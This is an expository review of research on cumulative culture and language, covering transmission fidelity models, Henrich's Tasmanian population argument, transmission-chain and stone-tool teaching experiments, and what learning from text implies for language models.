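# Language as a carrier of cumulative culture, and what it implies for machines that learn from text

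## What cumulative culture is and where language comes in

Cumulative culture is the knowledge and practices that people have improved over generations until no one could have invented them alone. Examples include boats, medicines and long division. Biologists, psychologists and anthropologists study it because it could explain human success without relying on exceptional individual brains. People in the Kalahari desert, on the Arctic ice and in the forests of Paraguay have much the same brains, but each group learns different things from earlier generations. Many of these researchers also think that people pass on much of this culture through language. That claim has become relevant to language models, which are computer systems that learn mostly from text that people have written.

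Cumulative culture starts with social learning, which means learning from others or from what they have made, rather than by one's own trial and error. Many animals learn this way, but what they learn doesn't necessarily build up over time. Meerkat pups, for example, learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but the habit has never developed further. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, use the meerkats as an example of culture that isn't cumulative, and set four conditions for culture that is: someone changes a behaviour or its product; others learn the change from them; the change improves performance by some measure, such as the sharpness of a blade or the length of a route; and the cycle repeats, so that one improvement builds on another.

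In the 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello called this cycle the ratchet effect. A ratchet turns in one direction only, and in a similar way people keep improvements and build on them instead of losing them when the inventor dies. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, writing in the same decade, stressed the outcome, which is behaviours that "no single human individual could invent on their own". The two descriptions overlap, but Boyd and Richerson's is harder to satisfy. In one experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton review, researchers paired a homing pigeon that knew a route with a naive bird, then replaced the experienced bird with another naive one, and so on for five "generations". The routes ended up shorter than those of birds that flew alone or in unchanging pairs. That meets all four conditions, yet the pigeons were refining a single trait towards a fixed optimum. Human technology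 branches, recombines and finds new uses for old parts, and it soon reaches a point where nobody could rediscover the whole in a lifetime. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* suggests that even this stricter sense may not be unique to humans. The stricter sense still matters most for language, because the more knowledge learners could not rediscover for themselves, the more they depend on how it is passed on to them.

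### A recipe as an example

Bitter manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that grows well in poor tropical soils, partly because its poisons keep insects away. Those poisons release hydrogen cyanide when someone eats the root. Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution, made the preparation of manioc a standard example in *The Secret of Our Success*, and the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints the passage. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink, but must let the fibre and starch sit for two more days before baking and eating them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

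Suppose one of them skipped every step except boiling to save time. Boiling alone takes away the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so she would conclude that the other steps were unnecessary. She would be wrong, but the resulting harm (goitre, nerve damage, paralysis of the legs) would appear only after years of eating, and hardly anyone would connect it with a food that had always tasted fine. Henrich calls such a procedure causally opaque because the person who carries it out cannot readily tell what each step is for. He concludes that natural selection has favoured people who trust inherited practice over their own judgement.

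Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, accept that the recipe would be hard for one person to invent but doubt that cooks follow it on faith. They asked Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each step, whether the two days of waiting changed the bread. During the wait, the dough ferments and turns sour like sourdough, and people prefer the resulting texture. Waiting also takes no effort, unlike grating. A cook may therefore have her own reason to keep the final step, other than removing cyanide. Mercier and Morin admit that Tukanoans may acquire the taste by growing up with the bread, and they propose testing this by offering both versions to people from other cultures.

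Their objection casts doubt on the explanation of how the manioc recipe stays intact, but not on its status as a case of cumulative culture. Henrich's explanation depends entirely on transmission fidelity, the share of one generation's knowledge that the next acquires intact. Formal models of cultural evolution also make the growth of culture depend on it. If Mercier and Morin are right, learners' own preferences can repair some of what copying loses. Neither account requires an inventor of genius. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, argue that fairly weak individual intelligence, applied by a whole population over many generations, produces adaptations that no single inventor could. Even objects as simple as the paper clip and the dinner fork developed through a series of worse versions.

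### Three jobs for language

A child could learn much of how to process manioc by watching and helping. Researchers who think language matters for cumulative culture therefore have to explain what it adds, and they propose at least three different roles for it.

One role of language in cumulative culture is to transmit know-how, the knowledge of how to do something. Laland (2016), in *The origins of language in teaching*, argues that language first evolved so that people could teach their relatives. Telling someone where to find food takes less effort than leading them there. Language also makes teaching more precise and lets teachers describe things that are abstract, past or distant. A child can be told that certain berries are poisonous instead of having to see someone fall ill. Language is less effective for teaching tacit knowledge, the know-how that its holder cannot fully state. An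 experienced cook, for example, may judge by touch when dough is ready but be unable to explain fully what to feel for.

Language may also supply abstractions, which are categories or relations that group different cases by what they share, such as "seven" or "cause". Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, point out that very few people could invent number words, while children learn them as they learn to talk. On their view, every vocabulary holds thousands of such discoveries, which are much easier to learn than to make. Unlike passing on know-how, this doesn't require anyone to state a fact or give an instruction. A child who has learned to use "seven" correctly has learned a way to sort collections of things. Heyes (2018), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, goes further, arguing that cultural evolution has shaped the human capacity for language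 itself, along with imitation and the ability to read other minds.

The remaining job of language is to help people think, which needs no listener. Someone who counts under her breath, or talks herself through assembling a cupboard, is using language this way. Lupyan et al. believe that this use matters a great deal, and cite experiments in which people learned rules less well when experimenters interfered with their use of language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, disagree, chiefly because some people who have lost most of their language to brain damage can still solve mathematical problems and reason about causes.

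Laland emphasizes transmission, as do Fedorenko and colleagues, although Laland is concerned with how language began and Fedorenko and colleagues with what it does in adults today. Lupyan et al. emphasize abstractions and thinking. Henrich's examples complicate these views because they include practices whose purpose nobody in the community can explain, so people can describe the steps to others but can't pass on an understanding of them.

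### Speech and writing

Most of the evidence about language and teaching comes from people in the same place. Laland describes a teacher who says "here" while pointing to where the pupil should strike the stone, or "no, this way" while moving the pupil's hands. The teacher can respond when the pupil asks a question, looks puzzled or makes a mistake.

Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017), in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, tested how much this exchange helps learners. Participants tied knots of varying difficulty. Some saw only the finished knot, some also saw stages on the way to it, and some could interact with a partner who already knew the knot. Interaction helped only with the most complex knots. This suggests that what text loses falls mainly on the skills that are hardest to learn. The experiment did not measure that loss, because no group worked from a written description.

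Morin, Kelly and Winters, in *Writing, Graphic Codes, and Asynchronous Communication*, class writing as a graphic code, a stable set of conventions that gives meanings to lasting images, as a spoken language gives meanings to sounds. An unrecorded spoken sentence survives only in the memory of those who heard it, while a written one can reach a reader on another continent or several centuries later, who can reread it and compare it with other texts. Writing therefore counts as a cultural technology. Like print and the library catalogue, it is a means of storing, reorganising and passing on what people know.

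But a writer and reader share no surroundings. The writer has to guess what the reader doesn't know, and must either describe or leave out anything they could have pointed to in person. Writers also leave out what they expect any reader to know already. For example, someone who writes a recipe that says to knead dough until smooth relies on the cook having hands and some memory of what smooth dough feels like. The written record, meaning the text that people have left behind and that language models learn from, is therefore a partial copy of human culture. It contains many facts, arguments and explicit instructions, but less of what people usually show each other.

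### Transmission chains

Cultural change is usually too slow to watch, so researchers create small versions of it in the laboratory. In a transmission chain, each participant learns from the one before. The first person might read and retell a story, or build a paper aeroplane. The second sees only that result and produces another, which the third person learns from. Researchers run many separate chains to distinguish changes that recur from accidents in a single chain.

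*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple transmission-chain experiment by Kempe and colleagues. Participants resized a picture of a stone handaxe to match the previous participant's version as closely as they could. People cannot see differences in size below about 3 per cent, so small errors go unnoticed at every step. If the errors are random, the average size across many chains should stay the same while the individual chains drift apart. If each copy multiplies the size by an independent random factor, the variance of the logarithm of size after *n* copies is *n* times the variance that one copy adds. The spread did grow, at a rate that fitted an error threshold of 3.43 per cent.

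However, errors are often far from random, and we can then infer something about the learners from how the material changes along the chain. In iterated learning, each learner's output becomes the next learner's data, and what people pass on tends to drift towards their prior, which is what they expect before seeing the data. The effect can also occur without language, as in an experiment Caldwell and colleagues describe in which baboons reproduced patterns on touchscreens. Each baboon's response became the next one's target, and the patterns became strikingly regular.

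Chain experiments are better evidence of what changes in transmission than of what one person could achieve alone. A rise in performance from one participant to the next does not prove that the group has outdone what one person could manage. Some critics therefore want a lone participant to have as much time as the whole chain had together. Derex and colleagues doubt that this comparison is fair, since a lone worker gets faster with practice and remembers failed attempts that would be lost in a chain, but may also lose interest. No experiment lasts a lifetime, so none can show that an individual could never have invented something. Chains also differ from life outside the laboratory, where people learn from many others rather than from a single predecessor.

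### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its first and largest stage of training is pretraining, on text written mostly by people. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to make the one that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word or fragment, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Lupyan et al. note that predicting "morning" after "Good" takes little more than counting which words follow which. Predicting the last line of a proof or the next step of a recipe is harder,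 and a model that has learned something about proofs or cooking will receive a smaller penalty.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not yet good at following requests. Developers usually add a smaller stage of training on worked examples of tasks, such as summarising a document. They then often apply reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model produces answers to a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scores may come from human judgements, from another model that predicts those judgements, or from an automatic check such as running a program against its tests. Pretraining resembles social learning, since the model learns from what people have made. Reinforcement learning is closer to individual trial and error, although people still choose the tasks and decide what earns a reward. If a model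 shows a skill after both pretraining and reinforcement learning, that alone does not prove it could have learned the skill just from text.

If human intelligence rests on culture that language carries, what should a machine gain or lack by learning from text? The answer depends on which function of language one considers most important. If language mainly transmits know-how, a model should learn what people managed to write down and have trouble with what they could only show. If language mainly supplies abstractions, a model should acquire them with the vocabulary, whatever the text is about. If language is a tool for thinking, a model might reason better when it produces words before it answers. Researchers disagree about whether such models are another cultural technology or closer to learners in their own right. Models have also begun to add to the written record, which creates a risk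 of model collapse, the loss of rare content and accuracy when models train on the output of earlier models.

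## How copying lets skills accumulate

Knowledge builds up only if learners keep most of what the people before them knew. A toy model illustrates how much this matters. Suppose each generation keeps a share *f* of the items the last one knew, such as recipes or knots, and adds *n* new items. If the stock is *S* now, it will be *fS* + *n* a generation later. The stock stops changing when the items lost, (1 − *f*)*S*, equal the items added, *n*, so it settles at *n*/(1 − *f*).

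If each generation adds one new item, the stock settles at 2 items when learners keep half of what was known, 10 when they keep 90 per cent and 100 when they keep 99 per cent. Going from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the share lost each generation from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, which makes the final stock ten times as large. A society that still kept 90 per cent would have to invent ten times as much to match that. But the larger stock builds slowly, and a society that starts from nothing and keeps 99 per cent needs about 69 generations to reach half of it.

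The stock levels off in this version because people add the same number of items however much they already know. Real inventors mostly combine or improve things that exist. If they add a share *g* of the existing stock instead of a fixed number, each generation multiplies the stock by *f* + *g*. The stock then grows without limit if *g* is larger than the share lost and shrinks toward zero if it is smaller. When the two shares are nearly equal, a small change in fidelity can switch the stock between growth and decline.

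Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, found a threshold of this kind in a more detailed simulation. Their population starts with two of the ten simple traits that people could invent from scratch. At each step, someone invents another of the ten, combines two existing traits or modifies one, or the population loses a trait. Useful traits are less likely to be lost. After 5,000 steps, culture had built up only where the chance of a loss at each step was 0.5 or less, and it had built up much more at 0.4 than at 0.5. The loss rate alone accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in a combined measure of cumulative culture. The rate of combination accounted for 30 per cent and the rate of modification for 10 per cent. The rate of invention from scratch made no significant difference.

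Part of this result follows from how the model is set up. Since every step either adds a trait or removes one, traits can hardly accumulate when more than half of the steps are losses. Lewis and Laland therefore ran further simulations in which the rates varied independently, and loss still mattered most. They also point out that nobody in their model can invent something complex in a single step, which rules out any effect of a lone genius. The loss rate is only a stand-in for fidelity. They rely on earlier modelling in which accurately copied traits lasted much longer, and note that no one had measured how faithful different kinds of social learning are. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, which simulates the evolution of brains and social learning together, puts the threshold at a fidelity above 0.85 if social learning is already widespread, and close to 1 if it is not. The existence of a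 threshold is better supported than any particular value for it.

Faithful copying also takes time that learners could spend trying new things. Nakata and Takezawa (2023), in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, simulated learners who search a network of possible actions for rewards. Each learner had a fixed number of rounds, some spent being led along the route its teacher took and the rest exploring alone. More teaching led to better results over the generations when the best rewards were too far away to find alone in the time available, but more exploring worked better when the task was easy. Teachers who always demonstrated the route they rated highest did worse than teachers who sometimes strayed from it, which suggests that some variation in what people pass on is useful.

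### Henrich's model of population size

In the toy model, copying errors only do harm. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model in which they are also the source of improvements. Each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, say the best net-maker. Most of them end up worse than that person. A few do better, through luck or a successful experiment, and the best of them is the one whom the next generation copies. In each generation the average skill changes by

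Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

α is the distance by which the most common result of copying falls short of the original, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. β measures how much learners' results differ from one another. *N* is the number of people who learn from the same pool, which can be far more than one band or village if groups mix. The equation uses the natural logarithm, ln *N*, because the best learner's result usually improves as the group grows, but by less and less. The constant 0.577 comes from the distribution Henrich chose for learners' results.

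That curve is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a long tail towards high skill. Among *N* people drawn from it, the best, whom everyone copies, is on average β ln *N* above their generation's average. The learners' results peak α below that person's skill, and their average is 0.577β above that peak. The learners' average therefore exceeds the previous generation's by β ln *N* − α + 0.577β, which is the equation.

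Average skill holds steady when ln *N* = α/β − 0.577, so the critical population is exp(α/β − 0.577). Below it, the skill decays from one generation to the next.

| α/β | Learners who surpass the person they copy | Critical population |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1 in 21 | 11 |
| 5 | about 1 in 150 | 83 |
| 7 | about 1 in 1,100 | 616 |
| 9 | about 1 in 8,100 | 4,550 |

A slightly harder skill thus needs a much larger population, since each increase of one in α/β multiplies the critical number by about 2.7. Doubling the population adds only 0.69β to the change in each generation, whether it grows from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000.

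A larger β helps the skill improve. If learners make very different mistakes, some of the mistakes will be improvements, and the next generation copies those and ignores the rest. Fidelity in this model therefore involves both a consistent shortfall (α), which lowers skill, and scatter (β), which supplies the variation from which learners select.

Henrich checked whether the result depends on his assumptions. He found the same pattern when he replaced the Gumbel distribution with the logistic, another bell-shaped curve. He also let learners copy the best person only a share *p* of the time and their own parents the rest of the time. This multiplies the whole change in skill by *p*, so skills improve or decay more slowly, but the critical population stays the same.

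### The Tasmanian case

Henrich designed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, leaves out children and older people, and assumes that men and women learned different skills. That gives about 800 learners for each skill.

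According to the equation, 800 learners can sustain skills with an α/β of up to about 7.3, and 4,000 can sustain skills up to about 8.9. If isolation shrank the pool from 4,000 to 800, skills with ratios between those values would have decayed while easier ones kept improving. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, since Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real tool and hoped that experimental archaeologists would supply them.

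The archaeological record shows something like this mixture. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, but fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago, while stone tools became smaller and finer. Fish bones vanish from the record around 3,800 years ago, although the archaeologist Everett Bassett suspects that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich allows that the Tasmanians may never have had much of the rest of his list, such as boomerangs, so the direct evidence of loss is narrower than the contrast with Australia suggests.

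Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians made sensible choices. Seals may have been a better source of food than fish, and grease on the skin may have protected people from the weather better than clothing. Henrich replies by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived further from the equator in a similar maritime climate and also hunted seals. Yet they fished, wore sewn capes, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process that required seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and remained in contact with larger groups to the north. This makes climate an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, though it doesn't rule out a practical reason for any single change.

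In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject Henrich's account, largely because it assumes that everyone copies the best person. In simulations where learners copied the most common behaviour, or only a parent of the same sex, population size had no effect on skill. When learners copied people at random, population size had an effect only within a certain range. Many field studies suggest that children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents.

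Henrich's equation is consistent with his critics' view of the extreme case, because nothing changes when *p* is zero. But if people learn from their parents first and later copy an expert even occasionally, his threshold still applies. Vaesen and colleagues cite a study of Siberian hunter-gatherers who learned from their parents, then refined their skills in several ways, including copying successful people and copying the majority. Whether the model applies therefore depends on how people in a given society learn a given skill, which archaeologists can rarely determine for a population that lived thousands of years ago.

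Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a group with fewer gifted learners would give up a difficult technology. Imagine a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets, then loses some members to disease and catches only 90. It now has fewer people to feed, so it may well keep its nets. Its members could also practise more. Some experimental evidence suggests that copying error depends on experience. In a study that Derex and colleagues describe, people copied clay figurines along a chain, and the error threshold was about 8 per cent for experts and 15 per cent for novices. If practice can reduce α, a smaller population need not lose the skill.

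Another difficulty is that researchers define "complex" in different ways. In Henrich's model, a complex skill is one that is hard to copy, but archaeologists often measure complexity by counting a tool's parts. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* notes that other models of population size use still other definitions, so a test of one model may provide little evidence about another.

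Comparisons of living and historical societies give mixed results. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review in which more than two-thirds of the tests failed to support the population-size hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Population size may therefore matter in some societies, but it is a weak general explanation of prehistoric change, and the Tasmanian case alone is not enough to decide the question.

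### Improvement in laboratory chains

Unlike archaeologists, experimenters can control what learners see. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen asked participants to make paper aeroplanes that would fly as far as possible. As Nakata and Takezawa describe it, some learners saw only finished planes, some watched other people folding them and some were taught. Teaching had no significant effect on how much the planes improved over generations of learners. Caldwell and Millen also had people build towers out of spaghetti. In *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, Derex and Boyd (2018) mention spaghetti towers as a case where people improve when they see only what others have built.

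For simple objects, then, high fidelity doesn't require instruction, because a learner can work out much of the method from the product. Nakata and Takezawa suspect that paper planes were too easy for teaching to make a difference. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton gave people a harder task, building a basket from 13 materials, including string, skewers and drawing pins, to carry as much rice as possible. Here teaching did increase how much rice the baskets carried over the generations. Even so, people with no basket to copy could make one by reasoning about what would hold the rice, and others could work backwards from a finished one. Zwirner and Thornton expect this to become much less feasible as it gets harder to see how an object was made.

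A method of thinking may leave no object that a learner can take apart to see how it works. A sorting algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for putting items in order, such as comparing neighbours and swapping any pair that is the wrong way round. Someone who sees only the sorted list learns almost nothing about how to produce it. Thompson and colleagues studied how such procedures pass from person to person in an online experiment, published in *Science* in 2022, and found that selective copying preserved good ones. Derex and colleagues, who describe the experiment as having thousands of participants, conclude that selective copying of successful solutions is enough for cumulative improvement.

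Their conclusion supports Henrich's idea that choosing whom to copy can make up for poor copying. Many learners may garble a method, but it survives if a few get it right and the next learners copy those few. This requires learners to be able to tell who has succeeded, which is easy when everyone has a score but much harder with bitter manioc, where the harm from a bad recipe takes years to appear.

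Group size matters in some experiments too. Derex and colleagues had 570 people play a game in which they combined simple tools into more advanced ones and used these to make virtual totem poles. Some worked in groups of two or four, where each member could look at the others' discoveries. Scores rose with group size, and also from one generation to the next in chains of four people. Results from such small groups are weak evidence about a population of 800, but they show that a larger pool of people to learn from can help even when nobody is teaching.

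### Copying without understanding

Henrich's account of manioc implies that a technique can improve even if the people who use it don't know why it works. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. Participants tried to make the wheel cover one metre as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to spin, and an uneven arrangement can give it a stronger push at the start.

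Each chain had five people, and each person had five attempts. Everyone after the first could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their results. Participants were then tested on their understanding by picking the faster of two wheels. The wheels improved along the chains, but scores on this test did not. Some participants also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked. These theories could be wrong, and inheriting one sometimes led people to explore less.

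François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They argued that improvement depends on technical reasoning, which they define as the ability to reason without words about the physical properties of objects. In their version, participants who reproduced a predecessor's wheel could come to understand it better. People who worked on the wheel without a predecessor also came to understand it better, while those who did not take an active part in the task understood it less well.

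The two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Derex and colleagues showed in 2019 that a wheel can get better along a chain of people without each person understanding it better than the last. The participants may not have been copying blindly, though, since each had five attempts and could see what worked. Osiurak and colleagues showed that people do reason about such a task and learn from it, but an improvement can also come from a lucky change that the next person keeps because the wheel went faster.

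*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third run of the experiment, with 90 people in 18 chains. The wheels again got faster. The speed of the wheels people built was related to the quality of their written theories, but not to their test scores. Theories improved from the first generation to the fourth, by about 0.4 points per generation on a scale from 0 to 4. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was a poor measure because it asked people to compare wheels, whereas they had practised building them.

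This is a serious objection to the claim that understanding did not improve in 2019, but it does not show that understanding made the wheels faster. A person who inherits a fast wheel has better evidence for a theory, and participants also inherited the previous person's theory, so a good explanation in the fourth generation may owe more to the first three people than to the fourth. Their theories also relied on prior knowledge, since all the participants had probably learned some physics at school.

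Derex and Boyd studied more directly how copying affects understanding. Participants had to open a series of virtual safes by putting four keys into four slots in the right order, out of 24 possible orders. One hidden rule gave the solution to every safe. People played for 40 rounds, either alone or in groups of four. In the groups, anyone who had failed to open a safe saw the solution as soon as another member found it. This help stopped after round 30.

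When the rule was easy, people in groups had an estimated 99 per cent chance of opening a safe in round 30, compared with 34 per cent for people working alone. By round 40, ten rounds after the help had stopped, the chances were 57 and 42 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically clear. People in groups had seen far more solutions but learned less from each. Someone working alone needed three successes to have a better than even chance of knowing the rule. A group member who was still searching needed seven, and one who received a steady supply of answers needed 23.

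However, only 3 of the 40 people who worked alone discovered a harder rule, compared with about a third of those in groups. Most of the people who worked alone never found enough solutions to see a pattern. Copying reduced the effort people put into understanding, but it also gave them examples they would not have found themselves. When a problem is hard enough, the benefit of those examples can outweigh the loss of effort.

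*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works may succeed while conditions stay the same, but struggle to adapt it to new materials or a new environment. The wheel experiments used the same track and wheel from the first person to the last, so they show how a technique improves in fixed conditions but provide much less evidence about whether people could adapt it if the slope or the materials changed.

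## Teaching by showing and teaching in words

People in the wheel experiments could work out a lot for themselves because they could see both the wheel and how fast it went. A teacher matters more when the important details are hard to see. Most teachers talk and demonstrate at the same time, so it is hard to tell from everyday teaching what the words contribute. To find out, experimenters have let some teachers speak and limited others to gestures or demonstrations. How much words help depends heavily on the task. They add a modest amount to a manual skill such as making stone tools, and much more to a game whose rules the learner doesn't know.

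### Learning to make stone tools

About 2.5 million years ago, human ancestors began to make the sharp stone flakes that archaeologists call Oldowan tools. The toolmaker hits a lump of flint, the core, with a hammerstone to break off a flake. The blow has to land near the edge of the core, where the top surface meets the side at a suitable angle.

Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, had 184 students learn this skill in transmission chains. They compared five ways of passing it on:

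- Reverse engineering: learners saw only the flakes their tutor had made.
- Imitation or emulation: learners watched the tutor at work but could not interact.
- Basic teaching: the tutor could also slow down, turn to give a better view and adjust the learner's grip.
- Gestural teaching: tutor and learner could use any gestures, but no sounds.
- Verbal teaching: they could also talk.

A trained experimenter taught the first person in each chain. Each person had five minutes to learn, made as many good flakes as possible from one core, and then taught the next person. In the three teaching conditions, a tutor's pay depended partly on how well the pupil did.

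Among the first learners in each chain, the chance that a blow produced a usable flake was 0.03 with reverse engineering, 0.04 with imitation, 0.06 with basic teaching, 0.07 with gestures and 0.10 with speech. Watching an expert was hardly better than looking at finished flakes. Morgan and colleagues suspect that the strike is too quick for an observer to see where it lands or at what angle. Some of the benefit of teaching needed no language. Basic teaching raised the share of flakes that were usable from 0.58 to 0.72, and gestures and speech barely changed it further.

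The gains did not last. At the estimated rate of decline, the chance that a blow produced a usable flake in the verbal chains fell from 0.10 for the first learner to about 0.03 for the fifth, the level at which the reverse-engineering group began. Morgan and colleagues transcribed the speech in these chains and found that later tutors said less and got more of it wrong. Advice about the angle of the core soon disappeared, while advice about striking near the edge lasted longer.

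Morgan and colleagues attribute this fading to the short learning time, and expect that people who could practise between lessons would keep the benefits for longer. This is plausible, because a tutor who has barely learned to make a flake has little to teach. But the experiment did not produce cumulative culture. Talking made transmission more faithful, which slowed the loss of a skill that the first learners got from an expert, and nobody added anything to it.

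### Speech and gesture

Morgan and colleagues report strong evidence across their six measures that verbal teaching works better than gestural teaching. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, describe the same experiment as finding no significant advantage of speech on any of the six. These are the estimates for the first learner in a chain, with the range that has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value:

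| Measure | Gestural teaching | Verbal teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Total quality of flakes | 19.8 (14.6 to 26.7) | 23.6 (17.0 to 31.9) |
| Number of usable flakes | 21.7 (16.8 to 28.3) | 25.2 (19.4 to 33.0) |
| Share of flakes that are usable | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.77) | 0.73 (0.68 to 0.78) |
| Usable flakes per minute | 2.95 (2.03 to 4.36) | 3.37 (2.26 to 5.19) |
| Share of the core used | 0.51 (0.43 to 0.62) | 0.59 (0.48 to 0.71) |
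| Chance of a usable flake per blow | 0.07 (0.05 to 0.10) | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.16) |

Verbal teaching has the higher estimate on all six measures, but the ranges overlap each time. There could still be a real difference, because that depends on the range for the difference itself, which these figures do not include. Speech has its largest proportional lead in the chance per blow. If the two estimates are independent, a rough calculation suggests that speech multiplied that chance by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.5. The agreement of all six measures is weaker evidence than it looks, since they describe the same people hitting the same cores. Speech probably helped a little. The table does not support calling the evidence "strong", but the lack of significance does not prove that speech added nothing.

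Morgan's verbal group could gesture as well as talk. Cataldo and colleagues separated the two. Of their 71 students, some had no instruction and the rest had five minutes with the same skilled tutor, who used gesture alone, speech alone or both. The students then had up to 20 minutes to make flakes. Those taught by speech alone made 3.3 usable flakes on average, fewer than the 4.3 made by those without instruction. Those taught by gesture alone made 5.8, and those who had both made 5.6.

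These averages are a little misleading, because one person in the gesture group made 32 flakes. The medians were 3 for speech, 3 for no instruction, 4 for gesture and 7 for both. But the speech group also did worse than the gesture group on the quality of the flakes, the length of their cutting edges and the share that were usable. The speech group did not differ significantly from the uninstructed group on any of the four measures, though the uninstructed group had only ten members, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The speech group rated their instruction more highly than the uninstructed group did on two of three questions, although their flakes were no better.

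A beginner gets little from a spoken description of how to strike a stone, but speech may still help when the learner can also see what the speaker means. In *Teaching to make stone tools*, Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017) found a large benefit when they measured something that a count of usable flakes leaves out.

An expert taught thirty beginners the alternating method, in which the toolmaker turns the core over after each flake and strikes the scar that flake left. The beginners worked on identical bricks, which break in much the same way as flint. Ten could only watch the expert, ten could also exchange gestures with him, and ten could watch, listen and ask questions. Half an hour later, each had to repeat the procedure alone.

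With the expert present, 80 per cent of the flakes in the speech group followed the method, compared with 59 per cent in the gesture group and 6 per cent in the group that only watched. Without him, the share fell to 53 per cent in the speech group, 5 per cent in the gesture group and 2 per cent in the group that had only watched. The gesture group made almost as many flakes without him (172) as with him (175), so its members could still knock flakes off a brick, but they rarely followed the method.

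Lombao and colleagues distinguish understanding a method from having the physical skill to carry it out. Teaching by speech and by gesture worked about equally well for physical skill, but speech worked far better for remembering the method. They think that terms such as "percussion platform", the surface that the hammerstone strikes, helped learners remember it after the expert had gone. Being able to ask questions may also have helped, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The groups were small, and the test came only half an hour after the lesson.

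An earlier experiment by Putt and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They taught people, with or without speech, to make handaxes, a later and more demanding tool. According to Morgan and colleagues, those taught with speech copied the instructor's technique more accurately but lacked the skill to carry it out well. Their handaxes were no better than the other group's.

This matters for Laland's proposal that language first evolved for teaching. Morgan and colleagues argue that reliance on stone tools favoured better teachers and eventually speakers, and that poor transmission may help explain why Oldowan tools changed so little for 700,000 years. Cataldo and colleagues think gesture was enough for toolmaking and that speech may have evolved for other reasons, such as trade and dealings between groups. They point out that modern people rely so heavily on speech that one would expect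 it to do well in their test, which makes its poor result more striking. But all these experiments gave modern adults a few minutes of teaching in a craft that takes years to master, so they are better evidence about how beginners learn today than about whether gesture or speech evolved first.

### Messages between players

The hard part of a video game may be working out its rules. *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) used simple games in which every object is a coloured block. In one, a yellow block called George turns green "citizens" purple by touching them. The player can turn them green again by standing beside them and pressing the space bar, and wins by keeping at least one green for about twenty seconds. Players started out knowing little more than which keys to press.

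Eighty people formed ten chains of eight. Each person played ten games with only two lives in each, then wrote a message for the next player. The previous player's message was already in the text box, so they could add to it, correct it or delete it.

The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and the average rose by about 1.5 levels with each generation. Later players also needed fewer key presses to finish a level. The messages grew from a median of two sentences to six. About 80 per cent of the changes were additions and the rest were deletions. Players who had done well made more changes to the advice.

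The content of the messages also changed. Early players mostly wrote down how the objects behaved and what to do or avoid. Such statements became rarer in what later players added, while general strategies, such as not trapping oneself, tended to become more common. Concrete information about the rules and about what to do was most clearly linked to the next player's success. Message length made no difference after accounting for content.

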